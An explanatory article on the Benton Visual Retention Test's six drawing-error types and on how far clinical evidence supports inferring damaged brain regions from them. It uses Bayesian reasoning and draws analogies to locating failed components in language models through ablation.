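# From error types to failed components: the Benton Visual Retention Test and the analysis of AI failures

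## What is the Benton test, and what counts as an error in it?

The Benton Visual Retention Test is a short test of visual memory, visual perception and the ability to draw what one has seen. A psychologist shows a person ten designs made of simple geometric figures, one card at a time, and the person draws each design from memory. Clinicians give it to people aged eight and over, mostly to look for the effects of brain injury, dementia and learning disabilities.

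Scorers record how many drawings are wrong and how each one is wrong, for example whether a figure was left out, turned on its side, or carried over from the previous card. Some clinicians treat these kinds of mistake as hints about which part of the brain is damaged. People who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) systems often face a similar problem when they want to find the part of a system that produced a wrong output. Whether error types can help them depends partly on how well errors reveal the location of brain damage in people, and on why they do so when they do.

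### Origin and design

Arthur Benton (1909–2006), an American psychologist, developed the test from his wartime work. He volunteered for the US Navy in 1941 and, according to the obituary *Arthur L. Benton, Ph.D* (2007), examined servicemen with penetrating brain wounds at the San Diego Naval Hospital, where he worked closely with the neurologist Morris Bender. He described the test in a 1945 paper, "A Visual Retention Test for Clinical Use". Clinicians could already check immediate memory quickly with the digit span test, in which a person repeats a string of numbers. Benton wanted an equally short test for nonverbal material.

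*El Test de Retención Visual de Benton en lesionados cerebrales adultos* (Benito Vidal and Rovira Campos, 1985) traces the task of drawing designs from memory to an earlier series of ten figures by F. W. Ellis. Two other psychologists published performance norms for that series in 1940, but without data on reliability. Benton's version came with explicit criteria for each kind of error.

Abigail Benton Sivan wrote the current fifth edition. The publisher's product page, Pearson's *Benton Visual Retention Test*, dates it to 1991, but most reference lists give 1992. The test has three equivalent sets of ten designs, Forms C, D and E, so that a psychologist can retest someone without reusing the cards. Testing takes 15 to 20 minutes and scoring about five.

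The first two cards of a form each have one large figure. The other eight each have a horizontal row of two large figures and a smaller one to the side, called the peripheral figure. This layout makes the test sensitive to visual neglect, a condition in which a person with brain damage fails to notice things on one side of space.

Psychologists can give the test in five ways, or administrations:

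| Administration | Viewing time | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 seconds | Draw from memory at once |
| B | 5 seconds | Draw from memory at once |
| C | Card stays in view | Copy the design |
| D | 10 seconds | Wait 15 seconds, then draw from memory |
| M | 10 seconds | Pick the design out of four alternatives |

The letters C and D name both sets of cards and procedures. "Form C, Administration A" means the first set of designs, drawn from memory after viewing each one for ten seconds. The psychologist Lucero notes in *Test de Benton* that researchers have used Administration A the most. The multiple-choice version has its own cards, Forms F and G. In *Self-esteem in stabilized individuals with chronic schizophrenia*, participants viewed 15 figures and then had to find each one among three others, for a maximum score of 15. This version requires no drawing, so it produces none of the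 drawing errors described below.

### Two scores and six error types

A scorer can summarise the same ten drawings in two ways. The number correct, from 0 to 10, counts the drawings with no errors. The number of errors counts every mistake in every drawing, sorted by type. One drawing can contain several errors, so this score can be higher than 10. A 2025 pilot study of brain stimulation, *Effect of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on Memory and Emotional Recovery*, notes that the total can in theory exceed 24 but rarely does.

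The scoring system has six main error types, each with finer subcategories. The definitions here follow Lucero and Benito Vidal and Rovira Campos. Most of the examples are invented.

| Error type | What the scorer sees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | A figure on the card is missing from the drawing | No small circle at the side |
| Distortion | A figure has the wrong shape, or a different shape stands in its place | A square instead of a circle |
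| Perseveration | A figure from the preceding card appears again, or a figure repeats a large figure from the same card | The last card's cross turns up in this drawing |
| Rotation | A figure stands at the wrong angle, by 25 to 180 degrees | A triangle resting on its point |
| Misplacement | The figures stand in the wrong positions relative to one another | The small figure sits between the large ones |
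| Size error | The figures have the wrong relative sizes | The small figure is as big as its neighbours |

Suppose a card shows a large upright triangle on the left, a large circle on the right and a small square at the far right. The card before it included a large cross. The person draws a triangle resting on its point, a cross where the circle should be, and nothing else. The scorer marks one rotation for the triangle, one perseveration for the cross and one omission for the missing square. The drawing adds three to the number of errors and nothing to the number correct.

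If the other nine drawings are perfect, the person finishes with nine correct and three errors. Someone else might make one size error on each of three cards and finish with seven correct and three errors. Their error totals match, but their number-correct scores differ. Their error profiles, meaning the rates of all the error types taken together, also differ, because the first person made one omission, one perseveration and one rotation, while the second made three size errors.

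These categories describe errors in the drawing, whatever their cause. Leaving out the small square counts as an omission whether the person never noticed it, noticed it and then forgot it, or gave up on drawing it. The scorer also needs some context to choose a category. A cross in place of a circle is a perseveration here only because the previous card had a cross on it; after a card without a cross, the same drawing would count as a distortion.

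Trained scorers apply the categories consistently, though they agree more on some than on others. In *Interrater Agreement on the Benton Visual Retention Test* (1990), two raters independently scored the drawings of 277 men with an average age of 65. Their totals agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of .963 for the number correct and .974 for the number of errors. For the separate error types, the researchers used kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was .976 for omissions but .737 for size errors. On some individual designs it was lower still, at .440 for misplacements on the ninth and .480 for size errors on the tenth. Scorers rarely doubt whether a figure is absent, but they have to judge whether one is too large, so a profile that depends on a few size errors may partly reflect who did the scoring.

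An error count means little without norms, the scores of a reference population, because people without brain damage make mistakes too. In a 1956 study by H. J. Wahler, which Benito Vidal and Rovira Campos summarise, the comparison group averaged 4.7 errors and the patients with brain damage 8.4. Benton therefore compared each person's score with an expected score based on age and estimated intelligence before the illness. Among 100 patients with brain disease whom he examined in Iowa City, 57 percent scored at least three points below their expected number correct, and 36 percent at least four points below. A low score is therefore a reason to suspect brain damage, although many patients with brain damage do not have a low score.

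### From error type to damaged part

Both of those comparisons concern whether a person has brain damage at all. The types of error may also help show which abilities are affected. According to the University of Oslo's summary, *Benton Visual Retention Test*, interpretation is based on both the number and the type of errors, and aims to separate problems of memory, spatial ability and motor skill.

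Some clinicians also treat the type of error as a hint about where the brain is damaged, and two such hints recur in accounts of the test. Many perseverations suggest damage to the frontal lobes, the front part of the brain, which has a large role in planning and in stopping one action to begin another. Omissions of the peripheral figure suggest damage to the right parietal lobe, towards the upper back of the brain, which helps direct attention across space. How well the clinical evidence supports these hints is a separate question.

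The 2014 review *Using mice to model Alzheimer's dementia* uses the same reasoning when it treats many perseverations by a patient with Alzheimer's disease as a sign that the disease has probably reached the areas of the cortex responsible for higher cognition. *Visual memory profile in 22q11.2 microdeletion syndrome*, a study of a genetic condition in which a small piece of chromosome 22 is missing, compared two routes through the visual brain, a dorsal one that mainly handles where things are and a ventral one that mainly handles what they are. It counted misplacements and rotations as spatial errors, and distortions and size errors as object errors. It left out omissions and perseverations on the ground that neither relates to spatial or object processing, so it excluded the error type on which the review bases its inference. Researchers have no single agreed map from the six error categories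 to brain areas, and they choose a grouping to suit the hypothesis they want to test.

In all these cases, someone makes a reverse inference by observing errors and guessing which component is damaged. A component is any part that could fail separately, such as a brain region, a stage of processing or a module in a piece of software. A forward inference starts from a component known to be damaged and predicts the errors. For example, a neurologist might know from a scan that a patient has a frontal lesion (an area of damage from injury or disease) and predict perseverations. That prediction can be right even where the reverse guess would be wrong, because damage elsewhere may also lead to perseverations.

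The test's manual reportedly warns against relying too heavily on the reverse guess, and treats a high number of errors of a single type as a reason for further testing rather than a diagnosis. This warning comes from a general reference article that paraphrases the fifth-edition manual without quoting it. The article takes the frontal and parietal hints from a different book, an encyclopedia of clinical neuropsychology, so we can't credit the manual with those hints or assume that the warning was written with them in mind.

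Benito Vidal and Rovira Campos report that Benton was also cautious about the long list of supposed signs of brain damage that clinicians had built up from the drawings: rotations, perseverations, distortions and size errors, as well as tremor, trouble with acute angles and an inability to reproduce overlapping figures. He thought this knowledge rested mostly on clinical experience and should be treated as a set of hypotheses to investigate, not as established fact. Good research could in principle resolve that concern, but the manual's warning would still be needed, because even a well-confirmed sign can have more than one cause in an individual patient.

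### Language models in brief

Much of the comparison with AI concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has two main parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, for example from a noun to a pronoun that refers to it. The feed-forward part then transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both parts add their results to their input instead of overwriting it, so later layers can still use the results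 of earlier ones. Each part's computation depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training.

Researchers can deliberately damage such a model far more precisely than an injury damages a brain. In an ablation, they switch off a chosen part, usually by setting its weights or its activations (the numbers it produces while the model runs) to zero, and compare the model's output before and after. Because they know exactly what they switched off, they can make a forward inference, from the damage to its effect on the output.

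The last step, from probabilities to text, takes place outside the layers and follows rules known as decoding settings. The most familiar is temperature. If the model gives token *i* the score *z<sub>i</sub>*, and the temperature is *T*, then the probability of that token is

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. Take two tokens with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 the first is about 2.7 times as likely as the second, and at a temperature of 0.5 it is about 7.4 times as likely. Low temperatures therefore make the output more predictable and high ones make it more varied. Another setting, the repetition penalty, lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared.

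Either setting can change the errors in a model's output without changing its weights. For example, a model may fall into a repetition loop, writing the same sentence again and again, which is the closest equivalent to perseveration in a language model. Raising the repetition penalty may stop the loop.

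## How well do error types point to a damaged part of the brain?

A clinician could use error types to detect brain damage, to tell one disease from another, or to locate a lesion, and each use needs different evidence. Researchers test detection by comparing patients with healthy people, and diagnosis by comparing groups of patients who have different diseases. To test localisation, they need patients whose lesion sites are known from a scan or surgery. They can then check, for example, whether people with frontal lesions perseverate more than people with lesions elsewhere. The frontal and parietal hints are claims about location, but most research on drawing errors deals with detection or diagnosis.

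### Drawing errors in different dementias

The broadest evidence on diagnosis comes from *Qualitative Analysis of Constructional Errors in Neurodegenerative Conditions* (Crisci, Sagliano and colleagues, June 2026), a systematic review of 25 studies in which people with dementia, or with milder cognitive problems that may precede it, copied figures or drew a clock. The reviewers scored the quality of each study out of 16, and none reached the 13 points needed for a "high" rating. Two studies were moderate, 19 low and four unsatisfactory, mostly because the samples were small or unrepresentative, or because the researchers had not allowed for differences in age and education.

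Perseverations did not consistently distinguish one diagnosis from another. In one study from the review, Lima and colleagues (2021) asked 18 people with frontotemporal dementia and 18 with Alzheimer's disease to copy a cube. The patients with frontotemporal dementia, which damages the frontal and temporal lobes, perseverated more, as expected from the frontal hint. In clock drawing, however, Crisci and colleagues report more perseverations in Alzheimer's disease than in frontotemporal dementia. Other copying studies found similar rates in Alzheimer's disease and Huntington's disease, and higher rates in the dementia of Parkinson's disease than in Alzheimer's disease.

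Omissions were more frequent in Alzheimer's disease than in frontotemporal dementia or Huntington's disease, but less frequent than in vascular dementia, which results from poor blood supply to the brain. An omission could therefore count for or against Alzheimer's disease, depending on which other disease the clinician is considering.

Rotations look a little more useful. Beretta and colleagues (2019) found more of them in 35 people with Lewy body dementia, a disease related to Parkinson's, than in 25 with Alzheimer's disease. Mitolo and colleagues (2014) found the same difference in a smaller group with autopsy-confirmed diagnoses, but only in the assessment a year before death. Rotations were also more frequent in vascular dementia than in Alzheimer's disease, so a high number of rotations would still be consistent with at least two diseases.

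Some of these conflicts may come from differences in the error categories and tasks. The studies used different lists of errors, which the reviewers had to translate into a common scheme that counted omission as a form of simplification. Unlike copying a cube, drawing a clock on request also requires knowing what a clock looks like. Crisci and colleagues concluded that no single error is unique to one form of dementia, and that clinicians should interpret errors together with a patient's other test results and the course of the illness.

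Only one study in the review used designs from the Benton test. Grossi and colleagues (2002) had 14 people with frontotemporal dementia and 11 with Alzheimer's disease copy designs from Form C. Spatial distortions were the most common error in both groups, with no difference between them. With so few patients, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

Dementia is a poor test of whether error types can locate damage, because the damage spreads through several regions. The reviewers connect omissions in Alzheimer's disease with the temporal and parietal lobes largely because of what is already known about where that disease does damage. They also mention a study of patients with damage in limited areas, in which Chechlacz and colleagues (2014) still linked a single type of error, spatial drawing errors, to lesions in both the temporal and the parietal lobes.

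### More errors of every type

There is better evidence that the test can detect brain damage. Benito Vidal and Rovira Campos gave the standard memory version of the Benton test to 46 adults with various kinds of brain damage and 51 without, all aged 15 to 44. The patients averaged 9.4 errors and the controls about 5.3. Among the patients, 67 percent made at least three more errors than their age and estimated intelligence predicted, compared with 29 percent of the controls. The total number of errors is therefore useful for detecting brain damage, but a cutoff at three extra errors would miss a third of the patients and wrongly flag more than a quarter of the healthy people.

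The types of error added little to this. The table gives the number of errors of each type and each type's share of its group's total. The control group's numbers are scaled down to a group of 46 people.

| Error type | Patients' errors | Controls' errors | Share of patients' errors | Share of controls' errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 43 | 29 | 10% | 12% |
| Distortion | 155 | 87 | 36% | 36% |
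| Perseveration | 62 | 34 | 14% | 14% |
| Rotation | 66 | 32 | 15% | 13% |
| Misplacement | 86 | 51 | 20% | 21% |
| Size error | 21 | 10 | 5% | 4% |

The patients made more errors of every type than the controls, and 1.8 times as many overall. Each type's share of the errors was almost the same in both groups, and none of the differences in share was statistically significant. The researchers still singled out rotation as characteristic of brain damage because the patients made about twice as many rotations as the controls, but most of that difference reflects the patients' higher number of errors overall.

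This doesn't rule out localisation, because the study pooled patients with different lesions. If frontal lesions increased perseverations and parietal lesions increased omissions, combining the patients could hide both effects. The result does count against the idea that some type of error is a general sign of brain damage, making up a larger share of mistakes whenever the brain is injured.

Wahler's 1956 study gives such signs more support. Its patients with brain damage made 1.8 times as many errors overall as the comparison group, but 3.0 times as many omissions of the peripheral figure, 3.5 times as many rotations and 5.6 times as many size errors. Benito Vidal and Rovira Campos regard their own results as consistent with his, since rotations and size errors had the highest ratios in both studies, but their ratios were much smaller, at about 2.1 for each. Size errors are also a weak basis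 for a diagnosis because scorers agree on them least, as *Interrater agreement on the Benton Visual Retention Test* showed.

In a study of Parkinson's disease, a different set of error types separated patients from controls. Liu, Yuan and He (2023), in *Patients with Parkinson's disease demonstrate deficits in visual‐spatial memory*, gave a Chinese adaptation of the Benton test to 42 patients without dementia and 30 healthy people of similar age. Each person drew three sets of ten designs, one by copying and two from memory. The patients averaged 27.0 errors and the controls 21.8. The patients made significantly more omissions (9.6 against 7.4), distortions (8.4 against 6.4) and perseverations (a median of 4 against 3). Rotations, misplacements and size errors did not differ significantly.

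Looking for rotations as the typical sign of brain damage would have missed these patients. However, the significant results for omissions, distortions and perseverations are fragile. Their *p*-values lay between .019 and .035, while a strict correction for testing six error types would require a value below about .008, which none of the types reached. The mixture of errors was also nearly the same in both groups. Omissions made up 35 percent of the patients' errors and 34 percent of the controls', and distortions 31 and 29 percent. Liu and colleagues found that the total number of errors rose with the severity of the patients' movement problems and with the stage of the disease, which again suggests that the total carried most of the information.

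### Age and schooling

Error profiles also change without any disease. In *Age-associated changes in specific errors on the Benton Visual Retention Test*, Resnick, Trotman and colleagues (1995) analysed seven categories of error in 2,000 members of the Baltimore Longitudinal Study of Aging. Errors in every category increased with age, but distortions, omissions and rotations increased relatively more than the others.

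Old and young people might differ only because their generations differ, for example in schooling. The researchers therefore also followed 673 people who had taken the test three times. The same three types of error became more common as individuals aged. Women made more rotations and omissions than men, but men's omissions rose more steeply with age.

These results support the idea that error types measure partly different things, since otherwise ageing should have increased them all in proportion. They also make one person's profile harder to interpret. A 75-year-old with many omissions and rotations may have a lesion or just a profile typical of that age. To tell the two apart, a clinician needs norms for each error type at each age, because comparing only the total number of errors with norms would not reveal an unusual mixture.

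Reading ability is also related to the errors people make. In *Sources of Errors on Visuoperceptual Tasks*, Byrd, Jacobs and colleagues gave modified versions of the test to older African Americans. Reading level predicted their performance better than years of education did. When matching a single design, people with lower reading levels made a disproportionate share of their errors on items that differed in geometric shape, and fewer on items that differed in spatial arrangement. Someone who didn't know about a person's schooling could mistake that pattern for damage to the brain's system for recognising objects.

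### Error types, abilities and brain scans

If each error type reflected a separate brain process, errors that depend on the same process should tend to occur in the same people. Researchers can check this with factor analysis, a family of statistical methods for finding groups of scores that rise and fall together.

Gukasyan, Bhowmick and Moses (2019) applied one such method to the errors of 523 US veterans with varied psychiatric, neurological and general medical diagnoses. Omissions, misplacements and size errors were each consistent across tasks. For example, people who left out many figures when drawing from memory also tended to leave them out when copying. Rotations, distortions and perseverations made in copying formed one group, and those made from memory formed another. The researchers concluded that different mental processes produce these errors in the two tasks. If so, "perseveration"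 covers at least two kinds of error even within the Benton test, and a clinician would need to know whether the patient made the error when copying or when drawing from memory.

In a sample of 134 veterans, Gukasyan, Moses and Greenman (2019) compared types of memory error with four abilities from a standard intelligence test. Rotations were associated with perceptual organisation, distortions with working memory, omissions with processing speed and size errors with verbal comprehension. Perseverations and misplacements were associated with each other but with none of the four abilities, even though perseverations have the best-known link to a brain region. This is not strong evidence against the suggested link to the frontal lobes, because intelligence tests measure the ability to switch between actions only indirectly.

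The pairing of errors and abilities may not be stable either. Vickery, Moses and colleagues (2020) studied omissions in 143 patients at a veterans' clinic and found that they were specifically related to poor understanding of spoken language. A person might leave out a figure because of slow processing, because of trouble following the instructions, or because both problems tend to accompany more severe illness. Correlations in a mixed group of patients can't distinguish between these explanations.

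None of these analyses examined where the patients' brain damage was. *Visual memory profile in 22q11.2 microdeletion syndrome* came closer by comparing brain scans with two groups of Benton errors: object errors, tied to the ventral route, and spatial errors, tied to the dorsal route. The study included 71 young people with the syndrome and 49 without it, all aged 9 to 16.

When drawing from memory, the patients averaged 4.3 object errors and 2.7 spatial errors, a significant difference, while the controls made about two of each. The patients' results matched the pattern expected from greater trouble in the ventral route. The researchers also measured the thickness, volume and surface area of the cortex in 59 of the patients. Object errors did not correlate with any of these measures in the relevant parts of the temporal lobe, and spatial errors did not correlate with them in the upper parietal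 lobe. When the researchers retested 26 of the patients about three and a half years later, object errors had fallen from 4.4 to 2.9 and no longer significantly outnumbered spatial errors.

The researchers suggested that scans of the connections between regions might reveal a relation that the shape of the cortex does not, or that the tests were not specific enough to isolate either route. They also suggested that some patients may have learned to remember shapes by naming them, such as by saying "square" to themselves. In that case, an error would depend on the person's strategy as well as the state of their visual system.

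Abe, Kimura and colleagues (2021) compared the number of correct drawings with brain scans but did not analyse the types of error separately. Among 69 older adults without dementia, those with fewer correct drawings tended to have more amyloid, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease. The relation appeared in several distant areas, including parts of the right temporal, right frontal and left parietal lobes.

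### Perseveration and the frontal lobes

Researchers have tested the link between perseveration and the frontal lobes in patients whose lesions they had located. In 1984 Sandson and Albert distinguished three kinds of perseveration. In recurrent perseveration, a person repeats an earlier response after a different one, for example by adding a cross from the previous card to the present drawing. In continuous perseveration, a person cannot stop an action, for example drawing loop after loop when asked for three. In stuck-in-set perseveration, a person keeps following an old rule or doing an old task after it has changed.

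Stuck-in-set perseveration fits most closely with the frontal lobes' role in switching between actions. But the Benton test's perseveration errors are mostly recurrent, meaning that a figure from an earlier card returns. The drawing looks the same whether the person cannot suppress the old figure, which would be a problem of control, or remembers the new card so poorly that the old figure is all they have left, which would be a problem of memory.

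De Lucia, Grossi and Trojano (2015), whose study Crisci and colleagues include, counted recurrent and continuous perseverations separately in copies by 114 people with Alzheimer's disease and 63 with vascular dementia. In both diseases, people with moderate or severe dementia made more of each kind than people with mild dementia. Many perseverations may therefore mean that the dementia has advanced, whichever disease caused it.

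Most of the evidence from lesions of known location concerns the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. A person matches cards to four key cards by the colour, shape or number of the figures on them. The psychologist says whether each match is right but does not explain the rule. After ten correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning. Someone who goes on matching by the old rule makes a perseverative error of the stuck-in-set kind.

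*Wisconsin Card Sorting Test performance in patients with focal frontal and posterior brain damage* (Stuss, Levine and colleagues, 2000) compared 35 patients with frontal lesions, 11 patients with lesions elsewhere and 16 healthy people. Patients with damage to the outer surface of either frontal lobe, or to the upper part of the inner surface, made more perseverative errors than the healthy group. Patients with non-frontal lesions did no worse than the healthy group on any measure.

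The link did not hold for all of the frontal lobes. Ten patients whose damage was limited to the lower part of the inner surface, or centred there, made no more perseverative errors than healthy people. Their weakness appeared when the psychologist told them the three possible rules. They would start sorting correctly and then lose track of the rule, an error the researchers called set loss. So the type of error helped to distinguish lesions in different parts of the frontal lobes, but only under particular instructions.

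Stuss and colleagues also counted how often patients exactly repeated a response that the psychologist had just called wrong. Very few non-frontal patients made this error, and they considered it a true sign of frontal damage outside the lower inner region. This is about the strongest clinical evidence that an error type can show where the damage is.

The selection of patients limits how far the finding extends. Six of the 11 non-frontal patients had had part of a temporal lobe removed, and only two had parietal lesions. The researchers also excluded patients with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, or with visible neglect. This was reasonable, because a person who cannot understand the instructions or see all the cards may fail for reasons unrelated to switching rules. But a clinician who starts from the errors must rule out these causes with other tests before treating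 the errors as evidence of a frontal lesion.

Larger collections of studies show a weaker link. *Executive Function and the Frontal Lobes* (Alvarez and Emory, 2006) reviewed 25 studies of card sorting after brain lesions. In 10 of 16 comparisons, patients with frontal lesions did worse than patients with lesions elsewhere. Grafman and colleagues (1990), in one of the largest studies, found no such difference in 309 people with penetrating brain wounds. Teuber and colleagues (1951) studied gunshot wounds and found more errors in patients with damage towards the back of the brain than in those with damage towards the front.

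Alvarez and Emory also combined the results of 27 studies that used card sorting or one of two other supposed frontal tests. They measured the gap between groups in standard deviations, a unit based on the spread of scores. Frontal patients scored 1.05 standard deviations worse than healthy people but only 0.57 worse than patients with other lesions. If scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen frontal patient would do worse than a random healthy person about 77 percent of the time, and worse than a random patient with a lesion elsewhere about 66 percent of the time. If the groups did not differ, each figure would be 50 percent. Alvarez and Emory concluded that the tests are sensitive (they tend to pick up frontal damage) but not specific (other damage can produce the same poor scores).

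Demakis (2003), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Sensitivity of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test*, pooled studies that compared patients with frontal damage to patients with damage further back. The frontal patients did significantly worse on every measure except non-perseverative errors. Perseverative errors therefore help locate the damage in a way that other sorting errors do not. They did not indicate which side was damaged, since patients with left and right frontal lesions performed similarly.

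By contrast, *The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test and the cognitive assessment of prefrontal executive functions* (2009), a critical review, concluded that the traditional test fails to discriminate between frontal and non-frontal lesions. The two conclusions can be reconciled, because groups can differ on average while overlapping so much that one person's score is a poor guide to which group they belong to. How well a score predicts frontal damage also depends on how common such damage is among the people tested.

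The card-sorting results only indirectly support the idea that perseverations on the Benton test may point to frontal damage. They concern a different kind of perseveration, and none of these studies compared Benton perseverations in patients with frontal and non-frontal lesions. If someone repeats many figures in a set of drawings, it is reasonable to test how well they switch between rules, but the repetitions are weak evidence that the damage is in the frontal lobes.

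### Omissions and neglect

Whether omissions suggest parietal damage depends on which side the missing figures are on, which a total count doesn't show. Damage to the right parietal lobe typically causes neglect of the left side of space. The small peripheral figure is on the left of some Benton cards and on the right of others, so a person with neglect should mainly leave out the left ones. If the missing figures are spread evenly over both sides, poor memory or slow processing is a likelier explanation.

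Drawing studies have rarely reported the relevant counts. Crisci and colleagues had a category for neglect-related errors, but none of the copying studies in their review reported errors confined to one side. This evidence against the hint is weak, because most of those patients had diseases that affect both halves of the brain, but it does show that omissions are common in people without recognised neglect. Kasai, Ishizaki and Meguro (2007), cited in the review, reported that people with Alzheimer's disease did not neglect the left side but were inattentive to the periphery. Such a person might well leave out the small figure on a Benton card, whichever side it was on.

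Even errors on the left have other explanations. Watson and colleagues (1993) compared 40 people with Alzheimer's disease and 36 healthy people who filled in the numbers on a clock face. Errors in the upper left quarter were the best indicator of dementia. People usually number a clock clockwise from the top, so they reach that quarter last, and anyone who has spaced the earlier numbers badly will have too much or too little room there, even if they don't neglect the left side. The study also received the lowest quality score in the review, 3 out of 16.

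A clinician who suspects neglect can repeat the test with the card in view. Someone who forgot the left-hand figure should now draw it, while someone with neglect may leave it out again.

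## When can a pattern of errors identify the part that failed?

Showing the card a second time helps a clinician tell forgetting from neglect, because the two would lead to different drawings. An error is evidence of damage to a component only if the error would be less likely with that component intact. Bayes' rule specifies exactly how much such evidence should change a clinician's mind.

### Weighing a sign with Bayes' rule

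The best-known analysis of reverse inference concerns brain imaging. When researchers see activity in an unexpected brain region, they often conclude that their participants were engaged in a particular mental process, such as receiving a reward, because other studies found the same region active during that process. Poldrack pointed out in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006) that this doesn't follow, because the region may be active during other processes too. The conclusion would be certain only if the region were active during that process and at no other time.

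Poldrack wrote about researchers who infer a mental process from brain activity, whereas a clinician infers a damaged component from errors. He noted, however, that reverse inferences from behaviour have the same limits. In a companion article, Henson (2006) used "forward inference" to mean choosing between theories of the mind by comparing patterns of brain activity, not predicting errors from known damage.

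Bayes' rule connects the forward and reverse directions. If *F* stands for frontal damage and *S* for a sign such as many perseverations, then

*P*(*F* | *S*) = *P*(*S* | *F*) *P*(*F*) / [*P*(*S* | *F*) *P*(*F*) + *P*(*S* | not *F*) *P*(not *F*)].

Here *P*(*F*) is the probability of frontal damage before the test, and *P*(*F* | *S*) is its probability after the clinician has seen the sign. The forward probabilities, *P*(*S* | *F*) and *P*(*S* | not *F*), are the frequencies of the sign in patients with and without frontal damage, respectively.

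In an invented example, 20 percent of a clinic's patients have frontal damage, and high perseveration appears in 50 percent of them and in 20 percent of the other patients. Out of 1,000 patients, 200 have frontal damage, and 100 of those show high perseveration. Of the other 800, 160 show it. Of the 260 patients with high perseveration, 100 have frontal damage. The sign therefore raises the probability of frontal damage from 20 percent to about 38 percent, but most patients who show it do not have frontal damage.

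The same calculation is shorter with odds. The odds of frontal damage start at 1 to 4, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio is the sign's frequency with the damage divided by its frequency without it, which is 50/20, or 2.5. Multiplying the two gives odds of 0.625, which is again a probability of about 38 percent. The same sign would raise the probability to 12 percent if 5 percent of the clinic's patients had frontal damage, and to 71 percent if half of them did.

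Suppose the patient also has trouble switching rules in a card-sorting test. This sign appears in 60 percent of frontal patients and 20 percent of the others, so its likelihood ratio is 3. If the two signs are independent, the odds become 0.625 × 3, or about 1.9, and the probability of frontal damage rises to about 65 percent. Independence means that within each group, patients who show one sign are no more likely than the rest to show the other.

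Signs of brain damage are often not independent, because severe illness tends to produce many of them at once. Suppose that among patients without frontal damage, those who perseverate are often severely ill, so that 40 percent of them also have trouble switching rules. Among frontal patients who perseverate, the figure is still 60 percent. The second sign then has a likelihood ratio of 60/40, or 1.5, and the probability of frontal damage rises to 48 percent instead of 65. If the two signs always occurred together, the second would add no information. The patients of Benito Vidal and Rovira Campos, for instance, made more errors of all six types, so a clinician who treated each raised count as a separate sign would count much of the same evidence several times.

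Poldrack estimated a likelihood ratio from a database of 3,222 comparisons from imaging experiments. He looked for activity in Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe long associated with speech. The region was active in 19.1 percent of comparisons that involved language and 8.5 percent of those that did not, which gives a ratio of about 2.3. Someone who thought a task was 50 percent likely to involve language should raise that estimate to 69 percent after seeing activity there. By a common convention, a ratio between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, one between 3 and 10 is moderate, and one above 10 is strong.

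The result depended on how narrowly he defined the region. A cube 40 millimetres wide gave a ratio of 1.7, and one 4 millimetres wide gave 4.5. Narrow error categories may have the same advantage. The exact repetitions that Stuss and colleagues counted in card sorting, for example, were a better sign of frontal damage than a poor overall score. But fewer errors fall into a narrow category, so a clinician needs a longer test to measure how often they occur.

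### Four assumptions about damage

The forward probabilities in Bayes' rule come from other patients. Applying them to a new patient requires assumptions about how minds are built and how they break down. Cognitive neuropsychologists, who study normal mental processes through the effects of brain damage, have discussed these assumptions since the 1980s, especially in papers by Alfonso Caramazza in 1984 and 1986 and in a 1988 book by Tim Shallice.

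The most basic assumption is that the mind has separable components, which Caramazza called modularity, and that damage can impair one while sparing others, which he called fractionation. If remembering a figure and placing it correctly on the page depended on exactly the same components, no pattern of omissions and misplacements could show which ability had failed.

Researchers also assume that everyone's mind has the same basic design, which Caramazza called universality. Without this assumption, findings from one patient would reveal little about the next. For example, if someone remembers the Benton shapes by naming them, as the young people may have done, damage to language could produce distortions that would suggest a visual problem in another person.

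A third assumption, which Shallice called subtractivity, is that damage takes away from the normal system and adds no new mechanism. The patient's behaviour should then be what the normal system produces without the damaged component. This assumption can fail even when nothing new grows in the brain, for instance if a patient who knows that his memory is poor starts to guess.

The fourth assumption is that the system does not reorganise itself after the damage. Caramazza's term "transparency" covers both this assumption and subtractivity. Patients often take the Benton test months or years after an injury, when they have had time to recover, practise and find ways around their difficulties. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), considered what happens when a damaged artificial neural network is retrained on its original material. Retraining tends to widen the gap between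 what the network still does well and what it does badly, and in extreme cases can reverse it. The errors then reflect both the original damage and the recovery.

### Double dissociation

The assumption that components are separable needs its own evidence, and neuropsychologists have drawn much of it from patients with contrasting impairments. If a patient does much better on one task than on another, the tasks dissociate. This alone does not show that the tasks use different components, since one may simply be harder. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a person with an injured knee who can walk but not run, because running demands more of the same knee.

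A double dissociation adds a patient with the opposite pattern. Bullinaria describes two people with acquired reading disorders. KT read all the regular words and invented words in a test, but only 47 percent of irregular words, whose pronunciation does not follow the usual rules. WB read 90 percent of real words but could not read even the simplest invented ones. The difficulty of the words alone cannot explain both patients' errors. Many researchers concluded that reading aloud has two routes, one for looking up known words and one for applying rules to letters.

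Some contrasts that look like double dissociations can be explained by different degrees of damage to a single component. Suppose two tasks depend on the same component. Performance on task 1 drops sharply after slight damage and then levels off, while performance on task 2 holds up at first and then collapses. A mildly affected patient will do better on task 2 than on task 1, and a severely affected patient will show the opposite pattern. But the mildly affected patient will do better than the severely affected one on both tasks. Evidence for separate components is therefore stronger when each patient outperforms the other on one of the tasks.

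Two patients with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which people misread words as others with related meanings, met this stricter standard. CAV correctly read 55 percent of abstract words and 36 percent of concrete ones, while PW correctly read 13 percent and 67 percent. One possible explanation is that the brain processes abstract and concrete words in separate components.

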